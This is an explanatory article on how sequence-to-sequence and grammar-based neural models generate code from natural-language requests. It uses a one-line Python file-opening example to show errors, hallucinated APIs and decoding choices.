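# Generating code from natural language with sequence-to-sequence models, and the risk of wrong but plausible code

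## Requests, code and the ways code can be wrong

Code generation from natural language is the automatic writing of program code from a request in ordinary words. Today's systems are neural networks descended from sequence-to-sequence models, which read one string of symbols and write another, piece by piece. Researchers first built those models to translate between human languages. Programmers use code generation systems inside their editors and through chat assistants. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, write that language models now produce a large share of the code in live use. The output usually looks like the work of a competent programmer, even when it does not do what the person asked, in which case it is wrong but plausible code.

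A request can be as short as "open the file f.txt in append mode". A short statement of this sort, which says what the code should do, is an intent. The piece of code that answers it is a snippet, and here the snippet is a single line of the programming language Python:

```
open('f.txt', 'a')
```

In append mode, whatever the program writes goes to the end of the file, after anything the file already holds.

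### What the line consists of

A model writes this line as a series of tokens, which are small units of text. The tokens here are roughly `open`, `(`, `'f.txt'`, `,`, `'a'` and `)`, though many models use smaller units and would split the file name into several tokens. The word `open` names a function, a ready-made piece of code that runs when a program calls it. The values between the brackets are its arguments, which specify the file to open and the mode to open it in. The order of the arguments matters, because `open('a', 'f.txt')` would try to open a file named "a" in a mode named "f.txt", which doesn't exist in Python.

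The function `open` comes with Python, but most functions that programmers use come from libraries, which are collections of reusable code. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), developers move common jobs into libraries because working out a procedure from scratch takes a lot of effort. A library's application programming interface, or API, consists of the functions it offers to other programs, their parameters and the order of those parameters. A parameter is a slot filled by a value called an argument. The Python documentation's *Built-in Functions* page lists eight parameters for `open`. The example fills two of them and leaves the other six at their defaults.

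A programmer has to install any library that does not come with the language before using it. The programmer gives the name of a package, which is a published library, and an installer fetches it from a registry, a public store of packages. JavaScript programmers mostly use the registry npm, and Python programmers use PyPI. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, any Python developer can publish packages on PyPI or install them from it, and each project's name must be unique. With few exceptions, anyone can therefore take an unused name, which is how an invented package name can become a security problem as well as a nuisance.

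### One letter

A translator between human languages can count on a forgiving reader. A sentence with a dangling modifier still communicates, as *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out, while a program with a mismatched brace does not compile. Mistakes that leave the grammar intact can be worse. The 2017 survey describes code as "semantically brittle", meaning that a small change, such as two swapped arguments, can alter what it does completely. In the running example one letter is enough:

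| Snippet | If f.txt exists | If f.txt does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| `open('f.txt', 'r')` | Opens it for reading and leaves it as it is | Fails with an error |
| `open('f.txt', 'w')` | Erases its contents, then opens it for writing | Creates an empty file |
| `open('f.txt', 'a')` | Keeps its contents and writes after them | Creates an empty file |

The `'w'` snippet differs from the correct one in only one of 18 characters, but it erases the file's existing contents. Write mode "silently overwrites" an existing file, according to *Writing Files*, a page of course notes from Loyola University Chicago. As the right-hand column shows, `'w'` and `'a'` behave identically when f.txt does not exist yet, so someone who tries the wrong snippet in a fresh folder sees a new file with the expected text and concludes that the code works. When the program runs a second time, it opens that file again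 and erases the text from the first run.

Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021) report a nearly identical case in *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*. They gave the request to open "f.txt" in write mode to a neural code generator and to a search of the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The generator produced the right line, with `'w'`. The first search result was also valid Python, but it opened a different file, users.txt, with `"a"`, and then added a username to it.

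Human language is ambiguous. A human translator can often preserve an ambiguity in the other language, but a code generator has to resolve it because code is, at least to a first approximation, unambiguous. The request "Open the file f.txt in append mode" is unusually complete, since it names the file and the mode, but it omits the character encoding. The snippet omits it too, so Python uses a platform-dependent default, and an accented name may come out garbled on another computer. A more natural request, such as "save the results to f.txt", also omits the mode, which determines whether the old results are kept or overwritten.

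### Errors and hallucinations

Researchers classify the mistakes in generated code in many ways, and *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, finds no universally accepted taxonomy. The distinction that Dasu and colleagues drew for a benchmark of impossible requests is probably the most useful for following the evidence. They define a code error as a bug in code whose functions and packages all exist, and a code hallucination as code that relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true.

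To tell errors from hallucinations, they imagine a perfect debugger and ask whether it could repair the code while keeping the things the code relies on. Their example of an error is a wrong boundary in an implementation of quicksort, a standard sorting method. The method is real, and the debugger only has to correct the boundary. Their example of a hallucination is a program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist. Debugging cannot create the module, so the programmer has to replace the import.

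By this test, `open('f.txt', 'w')` is an error, because the function and the mode are both real and the repair is one letter. `open_append('f.txt')` is a hallucination, because Python has no built-in function of that name and the repair is to use a different one. `open('f.txt', 'a', create=True)` is also a hallucination. A programmer might well want to specify that the file should be created if it is missing, but none of `open`'s eight parameters is named `create`. Whether a mistake is an error or a hallucination does not determine how much harm it does. Here, both hallucinations stop the program before it touches the file, while the error erases the file's contents.

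The line between an error and a hallucination is not always sharp. A model may generate a call to a function that exists but does not suit the purpose. Dasu and colleagues count this as an error if the function could meet some reading of the requirement, and as a hallucination if the model's output attributes behaviour to the function that it does not have. By this definition, `open('f.txt', 'w')` is an error on its own, but a hallucination if it comes with a comment that the file's existing lines will be kept. Classifying the same code in two ways seems a little awkward, but the difference is real because the false comment takes away the reader's reason to check.

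Other researchers use the word "hallucination" differently, and the differences are large enough to spoil comparisons:

- Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, apply it to any plausible code that fails to run as expected or misses the requirements.
- Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, apply it to all code that does not solve the problem, whatever the cause.
- Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, come closer to the narrow sense. They reserve it for code that conflicts with existing libraries, APIs or the context that the user supplied, and they compare a syntax error to a grammatical mistake in a sentence.

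*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) applies its definition of hallucination inconsistently. The definition requires fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements, but the categories also include syntax mistakes and violated requirements. A snippet with `'w'` in place of `'a'` would count as a hallucination in *CodeHalu* and *CodeTD* but not for Miranda-Pena and colleagues, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition.

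### When a mistake shows

For the person who runs the code, the name of a mistake matters less than the moment at which it comes to light. Some mistakes show before anything runs. Python begins by parsing a program, which means fitting its text to the grammar of the language, and this line fails for want of a closing bracket:

```
open('f.txt', 'a'
```

The parser prints the offending line with a small arrow where it detected the problem, as the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* page explains. No files are damaged. Models also rarely make syntax errors. Tian and colleagues tested 16 models on 105,958 code samples and found syntax errors from only nine of the models, with an average error rate of 0.20%. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found rates as high as 15.6% from larger commercial models of the same period, but the worst cases came from models that mixed English explanations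 with the code.

Other mistakes pass the parser and show when someone installs a package or runs the program:

```
open_append('f.txt')
```

Python's grammar accepts any name followed by brackets as a function call. Python looks for the function only when it reaches that line, and stops with a `NameError` if the function does not exist. A missing library typically gives a `ModuleNotFoundError`, a function missing from a library gives an `AttributeError` or an `ImportError`, and a parameter that a function lacks gives a `TypeError`. When asked to install a package that does not exist, the installer finds nothing under that name and stops, unless someone has since registered it.

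A sample in *CodeHalu* shows how natural such a mistake can look. The task was to work out when someone went to bed, given the present time and how long he had slept. The model Gemma-7B wrote a program that tried to print the answer with `strftime`, a real function that turns a time of day into text. But the program called it on a length of time, and Python's type for lengths of time has no such function.

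How soon the failure appears depends on the language and on when the faulty code runs. Some languages check names and reject an undeclared variable before the program starts. Python checks a name only when it runs the code that uses it, so a call to an invented function can go unnoticed for a year if that part of the program runs once a year.

The remaining mistakes never show to anyone who does not know the intent:

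```
open('f.txt', 'w')
```

This line is valid Python and runs without an error, but it doesn't do what the user asked. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the line with what the user wanted, either by reading it or by writing a test that starts from a file with something already in it. Mistakes of this sort appear to be the most common. Voronkova and colleagues attribute about 78% of the incorrect code from modern models to logical errors, where the code does not do with its input what the request specified. Their own experiments used open models of up to 34 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, so the exact share may not carry over to the strongest assistants.

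Hallucinations in the narrow sense can stay hidden in the same way. The line `open('f.txt', 'a')  # locks the file against other programs` contains only real code, but its comment is false. Dasu and colleagues sorted 2,542 hallucinated responses, nearly all of them answers to requests that nobody could satisfy, by the earliest stage that would catch them. Only 2% would not parse. Another 47% installed, imported or called something that does not exist, and 43% could run but made a false claim in a name, a comment or the explanation. The remaining 8% contained no code. Ordinary requests would give a different mix, but these figures show that hallucinations do not always cause an error message.

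### Who asks

Someone who already knows the modes of `open` is best able to notice a wrong `'w'`, but had less need to ask. Xu and colleagues write that programmers typically know what must happen next but not how to write it, often because the library is unfamiliar. This happens most to beginners, but also to experts, since new APIs keep appearing and old ones change. They also mention people in other fields who need a script to handle their data. Some users do know the answer and only want to save typing. They could judge the snippet, but reading it closely would use up some of the time they hoped to save. Xu and colleagues wrote this in 2021, before today's assistants, and did not count how many users are in each group.

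An unfamiliar name is also a weaker warning in code than in a letter or a newspaper, because programmers make up names all the time. According to the 2017 survey, identifiers, the names that developers choose for things, account for almost 70% of all characters in code. A reader who has never seen `open_append` has probably never seen half of the other names in the file either. A user could look up `'w'` in the documentation in a minute, but one who does not know that it erases the file's contents has no particular reason to. The function and the file name are right, and `'w'` seems to stand for "write", which is what the user wanted to do.

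## 2014 to 2016: translation models are applied to code

The first neural networks that wrote code from ordinary language were translation models that produced a programming language instead of a human one. Their design comes from two 2014 papers. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* described an encoder network and a decoder network, and used them to score phrases for an older kind of translation program. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used a similar pair to translate whole sentences on its own. The encoder turns the input, such as the request "open the file f.txt in append mode", into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The decoder then writes the output from those vectors one token at a time.

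### From words to vectors

The request has seven words, and for simplicity each counts here as one token. The model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, so it first looks up the seven vectors for the request. In Sutskever and colleagues' model, each vector held 1,000 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them.

The encoder in the early systems was a recurrent neural network, or RNN. It takes in the vectors in order and updates another vector, its hidden state, after each one:

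```
h_j = f(x_j, h_(j−1))
```

Here x_j is the vector of the j-th word and h_j is the state after that word. The function f contains additional numbers that training adjusts. The state after "open" reflects one word, and the state after "mode" reflects all seven.

Sutskever and colleagues gave the decoder only the encoder's final state, which was 8,000 numbers regardless of sentence length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a fixed-size vector could not hold a long sentence. In their example, a model with such a vector translated an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The French ended with a phrase that means "based on his state of health". The phrase is fluent, so someone who cannot read the English would not know that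 it is wrong. Neural translation models were making plausible mistakes like this before neural models were used to generate code.

Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate vector for every input word. One RNN processes the sentence forwards and another backwards, and the model joins their states at each word. The vector for "append" then reflects the words before it as well as the word "mode" after it.

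### Attention

The decoder now has seven vectors to draw on, and for each output token it takes a weighted average of them. The weights come from a mechanism called attention:

```
e_tj = a(s_(t−1), h_j)
α_tj = exp(e_tj) / Σ_k exp(e_tk)
c_t  = Σ_j α_tj h_j
```

Here t counts output tokens and j counts input tokens. The decoder has its own hidden state, which is s_(t−1) just before it writes token t. In the first line, a small network, a, scores how well each input token matches what the decoder is about to write. The second line converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third line uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the input vectors, called the context vector, c_t.

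Suppose the decoder has written `open('f.txt',` and has to supply the mode, and the scores are 3 for "append", 2 for "mode" and 0 for each of the other five words. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so "append" gets a weight of 0.62, "mode" gets 0.23 and each remaining word gets 0.03. Most of the context vector therefore comes from "append". The scoring network learns which input words belong to which output token as it trains with the rest of the model, so nobody has to label them.

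Attention greatly improved translation. Bahdanau and colleagues measured translations with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Adding attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. The model with attention also translated the sentence about the doctor correctly. The Transformer, the later design behind today's assistants, keeps attention but drops the recurrent network.

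### Choosing the next token

The decoder computes its new state, s_t, from its previous state, the last token it generated and the context vector. It then uses s_t to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which had 80,000 tokens in Sutskever and colleagues' model. It picks one token and uses it as input for the next step. The vocabulary includes a stop symbol, and the snippet ends when the decoder picks it, which should happen right after the closing bracket.

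The probability of a whole snippet y for an intent x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

```
p(y | x) = ∏_t p(y_t | y_<t, x)
```

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is all the tokens before it. The model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including tokens that would make the line ungrammatical. In their survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation*, KC and Morrison (2023) point out that such a model produces likely tokens, which are not guaranteed to form correct syntax.

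The simplest way to pick a token is greedy choice, which takes the most probable one at every step. The figures below are invented, but programs presumably open files to read more often than to append, so a higher probability for `'r'` is plausible.

| Mode | Probability of the mode | Probability of `)` after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'r'` | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| `'a'` | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
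| `'w'` | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Any other token | 0.05 | – | – |

Greedy decoding outputs `open('f.txt', 'r')`. The word "append" raised the probability of `'a'` to 0.35, but the model's tendency to open files for reading kept `'r'` slightly more likely. The user sees only the finished line, which would look the same if `'r'` had a probability of 0.99.

Greedy choice can also miss the most probable line, because the most probable next token may lead to improbable continuations. *Developing neural machine translation models for Hungarian-English* (2021) explains that checking every possible output is impractical because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the output's length. With a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^34 sequences of seven tokens.

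Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps a fixed number of partial snippets, extends each with every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. With a beam of two, the decoder drops `'w'` and keeps both `'r'` and `'a'`. In the table, the bracket is equally likely after either mode, so the line with `'r'` is still the most probable. If `)` had a probability of only 0.60 after `'r'`, because many calls that read a file also name a character encoding, the product for `'r'` would fall to 0.24 and beam search would choose the line with `'a'`, at 0.315. It would then have the right mode, but for a reason unrelated to the request.

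In translation, a small beam gave most of the gain from beam search. Sutskever and colleagues averaged the predictions of five networks and scored 33.00 BLEU with greedy decoding, 34.50 with a beam of two and 34.81 with a beam of twelve.

### What training rewards

All of these probabilities depend on the model's adjustable numbers, written θ. Sutskever and colleagues' model had 384 million of them. Training runs through a large set of pairs, here intents and correct snippets, and changes θ step by step to reduce a quantity called the loss:

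```
L(θ) = − Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x; θ)
```

The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and rises steeply as the probability approaches 0. KC and Morrison show that minimising the sum of these losses maximises the probability of the correct snippets as a whole.

The loss weights all tokens equally. If the model splits the file name into four tokens, the running example has ten tokens, including the stop symbol. Suppose nine of them have a probability of 0.90 and `'a'` has 0.35, as in the table above. The nine contribute 0.105 each and `'a'` contributes 1.05, for a total of 2.00. Although the decisive token is only one of ten terms, it contributes about half of the loss, so training does raise its probability. Training would do so just as strongly if the uncertain token were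 a choice between single and double quotation marks, where either would work.

A comparison of two imaginary models makes the problem clearer:

| | Nine routine tokens | `'a'` | Loss | Line from greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 each | 0.35 | 2.00 | `open('f.txt', 'r')` |
| Model B | 0.80 each | 0.90 | 2.11 | `open('f.txt', 'a')` |

Model A has a lower loss than Model B, even though Model B writes the correct line and Model A does not. A third model that assigned a probability near 1 to each of the ten correct tokens would have a lower loss than both, and with enough examples training tends to move a model in that direction. But this kind of training never runs the code. It rewards code that resembles what people have written, whether or not that code worked, and penalises a correct snippet that differs from the one in the training set.

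### The first systems that wrote code

In *On End-to-End Program Generation from User Intention by Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Mou, Men and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder on students' solutions to four programming exercises, with more than 500 for each exercise. A short comment before each program served as the intent. Given "find the maximum and second maximum numbers", the network generated a C program of about 280 characters, choosing the most likely character at each step. No identical program was in the training data, and the output combined the structure of one student's solution with variable names like another's.

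Four characters needed correction. The program declared a variable `x` where it needed `n`, wrote `max` for `max2`, used `==` instead of `<`, and returned a value that did not fit the function's type. A C compiler would reject the undeclared names. It would accept the `==`, and the program would then look for the second-largest number among those equal to the largest. This first example therefore already contained both errors that a compiler would catch and errors that it would miss. The experiment is weak evidence that a network can follow a request, though. Mou and colleagues said that the network did not understand the comment, which only had to select one of four kinds of program.

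Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep API Learning*, worked on a far larger scale. From 442,928 Java projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, they extracted 7,519,907 pairs, each consisting of the first sentence of a function's documentation and the sequence of API calls inside the function. Their system, DeepAPI, was an encoder-decoder with attention. Given "read text file", it would produce `FileReader.new`, then `BufferedReader.new`, then the stop symbol. It also distinguished "convert int to string" from "convert string to int", which contain the same words and which an earlier tool, SWIM, had failed to tell apart.

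DeepAPI scored 54.42 BLEU on 10,000 test pairs, against 19.90 for SWIM. Two developers also judged its answers to 30 queries and found 80% of the top five results relevant. It did poorly on some queries, however. For "get current time", the first relevant answer came tenth. For "copy file", only one of the top ten answers was relevant, while all ten were relevant for "copy a file and save it to your destination path". For "parse xml", DeepAPI left out the call that creates the parser. Gu and colleagues suspected that programmers often make that call in a different function, which would leave the training sequences incomplete too.

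DeepAPI returned the names of calls without their arguments. In the running example, a Java programmer uses an argument to make `FileWriter` append to a file. DeepAPI could have supplied `FileWriter.new` and left the user to decide whether to keep the file's old contents. The training queries were also a little artificial. They were descriptions of functions, which *Deep API Learning Revisited* (2022), a re-test on Java and Python, calls a proxy for programmers' queries. The person who wrote the description had usually just written the function and already knew which calls it used.

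Names such as `f.txt` were a separate problem. Early models had a fixed vocabulary and replaced any word outside it with UNK, a special token for "unknown". One of Sutskever and colleagues' French translations, for example, calls Ulrich Hackenberg, a board member of Audi, "Ulrich UNK". A reader can still follow a news item with a surname missing, but a program with UNK in place of a file name will not open the intended file.

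Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues (2016), in *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation*, let the decoder copy from the input. At each step their model chooses between generating a character and copying a word or a number from the request. They tested it on cards from two trading card games, *Magic: The Gathering* and *Hearthstone*, where the input is the text of a card and the output is the code that implements it. A third test used single lines of Python from the web framework Django, with descriptions that people had written for them. The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched the human code exactly:

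| Model | Magic | Hearthstone | Django |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.2 |
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| Ling and colleagues' full model | 4.8 | 4.5 | 62.3 |

Copying accounts for much of the gain, since the Django figure fell to 40.8 without it. On Hearthstone, the model's code matched the reference exactly for three of 66 cards. Exact matching is a harsh test, because code can be right without matching, but Ling and colleagues also examined the errors. The model copied names and numbers reliably, and most errors were in the card's effect. It got "Madder Bomber" right because the training set contained "Mad Bomber", which does the same thing with a different amount of damage. For "Preparation", it copied the name and the number 3 correctly but wrote code for an unrelated effect, which set a creature's attack to 3. That effect was valid in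 the game, and the name, cost and number were all correct, so a user who checked only those would have missed the error.

Ling and colleagues mention in passing that a simple method, which returned the most similar existing card, never called a non-existent function. This suggests that the models that generated code sometimes did.

### Continuing from a wrong token

During training, the decoder predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the human snippet, written y_<t in the loss, even where the model would have chosen different ones. In use there is no human snippet, so y_<t consists of the model's own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the decoder mistakenly writes `open('f.txt', 'r')`, it will probably continue with a few tidy lines that read the file. Each token follows sensibly from the last, so the snippet grows more coherent as it moves away from the request.

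The best evidence on fluent but wrong output comes from translation. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-English models on medical texts and tested them on medicine, law, computing, film subtitles and the Koran. Two bilingual judges marked translations as hallucinations if they were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They found hallucinations in 1–2% of medical sentences and 33–35% of the others. The German for "We found him" became "Do not pass it." A verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets.

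To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. For texts from outside medicine, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability only over the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable. The decoder was relying on its own earlier output and hardly at all on the German, so a translation that started wrong lost little probability later on.

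Wang and Sennrich then continued the training with a method that scores the model's own complete translations, which avoids exposure bias. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another. Most hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can only be part of the cause. Other researchers had already argued that its importance was exaggerated. Hallucinations increased with beam width, rising in one model from 27% with greedy choice to 33% with a beam of four and 39% with a beam of fifty. A wider search is more likely to retain a fluent but irrelevant sentence despite its improbable opening.

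*Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) attributes hallucinations mainly to the encoder. Across five kinds of text, the input vectors were worse at identifying the right translation of single words in sentences that led to hallucinations, by 15.2 percentage points on average. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, because a decoder that gets little usable information from the input vectors has little to rely on except its own output. The word "append" could cause this problem in Python, where it is also the name of the standard function for adding an item to a list. A model trained on examples where the word appears mainly in requests about lists may get very little information from it in a request about a file.

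The shift from medicine leaflets to scripture is extreme, and generated code is unlikely to ignore the request a third of the time. But a request about an unfamiliar library also departs from the training data, and people often ask for code because a library is unfamiliar.

### Rare facts and guesses

Gu and colleagues limited DeepAPI's input and output vocabularies to the 10,000 most frequent words each, so it could not output rarer APIs. They considered the decoder's tendency to produce common call sequences an advantage, because these are less likely to be specific to one project, but it is a drawback for users who need an uncommon call. Later models build names from smaller tokens, which lets them write any name, including rare ones and ones that do not exist.

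Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical account of what happens with rare facts. They begin with a simpler task than writing, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if a statement counts as valid whenever its probability exceeds a set threshold. They then prove that a model's rate of errors when it writes has a lower limit:

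```
err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

The term err_iiv is the share of statements that the model misclassifies in a test with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies at the threshold. Training on the loss described above tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. So a model that cannot distinguish valid statements from errors must often write errors, even if its training data contain none.

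A model can learn facts that follow no pattern only if they appear in its training data. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should get Einstein's right because many texts mention it. The researchers asked a leading 2025 model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

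Extending the theory from birthdays to APIs is an inference, but a natural one. Whether a little-used function calls its parameter `timeout` or `max_wait` is nearly arbitrary, and a model that has seen the function once or never in training can only guess. Names in code follow conventions more than birthdays do, so some guesses will be right, and the wrong ones will look conventional too. The theory explains an invented parameter better than a wrong file mode, since the modes of `open` must appear in training data many thousands of times. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, with regularities such as grammar, which do not. The rarity of syntax errors in Tian and colleagues' tests fits this.

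OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and the repair either passes its tests or fails.

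Suppose the 0.40 for the file mode `'r'` is the model's estimate of the probability that `'r'` is correct. Under right-or-wrong marking, writing `'r'` earns 0.40 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. With a one-point deduction, the same guess would earn 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 points on average, so abstaining would be better.

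When a programming request is unclear, asking a question is often more useful than guessing. A programmer told to "save the results to f.txt" may well ask whether to keep the old results. Scoring answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for such a question. DeepAPI also had no examples of one to learn from, because each of its 7.5 million training pairs matched a description with a sequence of API calls.

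## 2017 onwards: decoders that follow a grammar

The decoders of 2014 to 2016 chose each token from their whole vocabulary, so nothing prevented them from leaving out a closing bracket. They had to learn the programming language's grammar, along with everything else, from examples that could be scarce. The *Hearthstone* data had only 533 cards for training.

In *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation*, Yin and Neubig (2017) built the grammar into the decoder so that it could produce only grammatical trees. For comparison, they also tested Seq2Tree, a decoder that produces trees but has to learn from examples which ones are grammatical. Seq2Tree produced ungrammatical trees for 21.2% of the *Hearthstone* cards and 10.9% of the Django lines.

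### Building a tree

Every Python program that parses corresponds to an abstract syntax tree, or AST, which shows the program's structure under the grammar. The grammar is a set of production rules, and each rule states what a node of a certain kind may have beneath it. This is the rule for a function call:

```
Call → expr[func]  expr*[args]  keyword*[keywords]
```

A call has an expression for the function, then ordinary arguments, then keyword arguments, which are written with their parameter's name. The asterisk means any number, including none.

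Yin and Neubig's decoder builds the tree with two kinds of action. ApplyRule expands a node with a production rule, and the decoder considers only rules that fit the node. GenToken writes a token into a leaf, such as the name of a function. The decoder works from the top down and from left to right. When the tree is complete, an ordinary program converts it into code.

Their example is the intent "sort my_list in descending order", for which the right snippet is `sorted(my_list, reverse=True)`. Under the Python 2 grammar of the time, in which `True` is a name like any other, the derivation takes 21 actions:

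| Steps | Actions | Code so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | ApplyRule: the program is an expression, and the expression is a call | |
| 4 | ApplyRule: the call has a function, arguments and keyword arguments | `…(…)` |
| 5–6 | ApplyRule: the function is a name, and the name is a string | `…(…)` |
| 7–8 | GenToken: `sorted`, then a token that closes the leaf | `sorted(…)` |
| 9–11 | ApplyRule: there is one argument, it is a name, and the name is a string | `sorted(…)` |
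| 12–13 | GenToken: `my_list`, copied from the intent, then the closing token | `sorted(my_list, …)` |
| 14–15 | ApplyRule: there is one keyword argument, with a name and a value | `sorted(my_list, …=…)` |
| 16–17 | GenToken: `reverse`, then the closing token | `sorted(my_list, reverse=…)` |
| 18–19 | ApplyRule: the value is a name, and the name is a string | `sorted(my_list, reverse=…)` |
| 20–21 | GenToken: `True`, then the closing token | `sorted(my_list, reverse=True)` |

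The conversion program, not the decoder, adds the brackets, the comma and the equals sign, so the decoder cannot omit one. At step 14, however, the decoder could also have applied the rule for no keyword arguments. The result would be `sorted(my_list)`, which is grammatical but sorts the list in ascending order.

### Probabilities and copying

The earlier formula for the probability of a snippet carries over to a tree y, with actions in place of tokens:

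```
p(y | x) = ∏_t p(a_t | x, a_<t)
```

Training and beam search therefore work much as before, but the decoder's hidden state draws on more information:

```
s_t = f([a_(t−1) : c_t : p_t : n_t], s_(t−1))
```

The function f is a recurrent network, and the colons join vectors end to end. The vectors represent the previous action, the context from attention, the action that created the current node (p_t), and the node's type. For instance, when the decoder starts on the argument at step 9, p_t carries information from step 4, where the decoder chose the rule for calls. Removing p_t lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 10.6% on the *Hearthstone* cards, whose trees average 137 nodes, but hardly changed it on the short Django lines.

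Like Ling and colleagues' model, the decoder can copy a word from the intent instead of choosing from its vocabulary. The probability of a token v is the sum over both routes:

```
p(GenToken[v]) = p(gen) · p(v | gen) + p(copy) · p(v | copy)
```

Every term also depends on the intent and the earlier actions. As an invented example, suppose that at step 12 the decoder copies a word with probability 0.9, and that when it copies, it picks `my_list` with probability 0.8 and `order` with probability 0.1. The vocabulary does not contain `my_list`, so its total probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probability of copying `order` is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A real decoder can copy the wrong word, and in this case it would write `sorted(order, reverse=True)`.

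### Better scores and the remaining mistakes

The table shows the percentage of outputs that matched the human code exactly.

| Model | Hearthstone | Django |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 1.5 | 45.1 |
| Seq2Tree, with replacement of unknown words | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Ling and colleagues' model | 4.5 | 62.3 |
| Yin and Neubig's model | 16.2 | 71.6 |
| The same model without copying | 3.0 | 32.3 |

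Yin and Neubig's model beat Ling and colleagues' model, the previous best, by 11.7 and 9.3 percentage points. Yin and Neubig credit the grammar, though copying clearly mattered at least as much. Keeping the output grammatical seems to be only a small part of the grammar's contribution. When they picked the most probable candidate that parsed from the ordinary encoder-decoder's top five, its scores did not improve significantly. The tree probably helped more by shortening the task and giving the decoder its position in the program.

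They examined 150 of their model's failures. Only about 2% were equivalent to the human code, so exact matching was a fairer test here than it sounds. On Django, 30% of the failures had a variable name copied wrongly and 25% did only part of what the intent required. On *Hearthstone*, all the failures were partial implementations. The card "Brawl", for example, destroys all minions except one chosen at random. The model got the name and the cost right but wrote a loop that destroys every minion.

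A Django example shows a different kind of mistake. The intent described a function that takes `n` and returns whether `n` differs from 1. The model wrote `lambda n: len(n)`, which returns the length of `n`. This code is grammatical, but calling it with a number would raise an error because a number has no length.

Rabinovich, Stern and Klein (2017), in *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing*, split the decoder into many small networks, one for each construct in the grammar. One network selects between, say, a call and a text constant, another sets the number of arguments in the call, and a third fills in a name. The networks call one another following the branches of the syntax tree. On *Hearthstone* this decoder scored 79.2 BLEU but matched the human code for only 22.7% of the cards, or 15 of 66. Cards share much of their code, so the overlap stays high even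 when the effect is wrong. The decoder could also spell out names it had not seen in training, character by character, which is necessary for new variables but also allows calls to functions that don't exist.

According to the survey *Deep Learning Based Code Generation Methods* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Yin and Neubig's later system TranX (2018) again used the AST as the step between intent and code, and TreeGen (2020) combined tree decoding with the Transformer. A 2019 addition to TranX dealt with meaning more directly by reordering the candidates from beam search, partly by how well a second model could reconstruct the intent from the code. This could in principle demote `sorted(my_list)` for a request to sort in descending order, because the word "descending" is hard to recover from that code.

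### What a grammar lets through

The rule for calls requires an expression in the function position, and a name is an expression, but the grammar doesn't list which names exist. The derivation above would be just as valid with `sort_descending` at step 7 or `descending` at step 16. In the same way, a decoder can produce `open_append('f.txt')` and `open('f.txt', 'a', create=True)`, the two hallucinations from the running example. To exclude them, the decoder needs facts from outside the grammar, such as a list of a library's functions.

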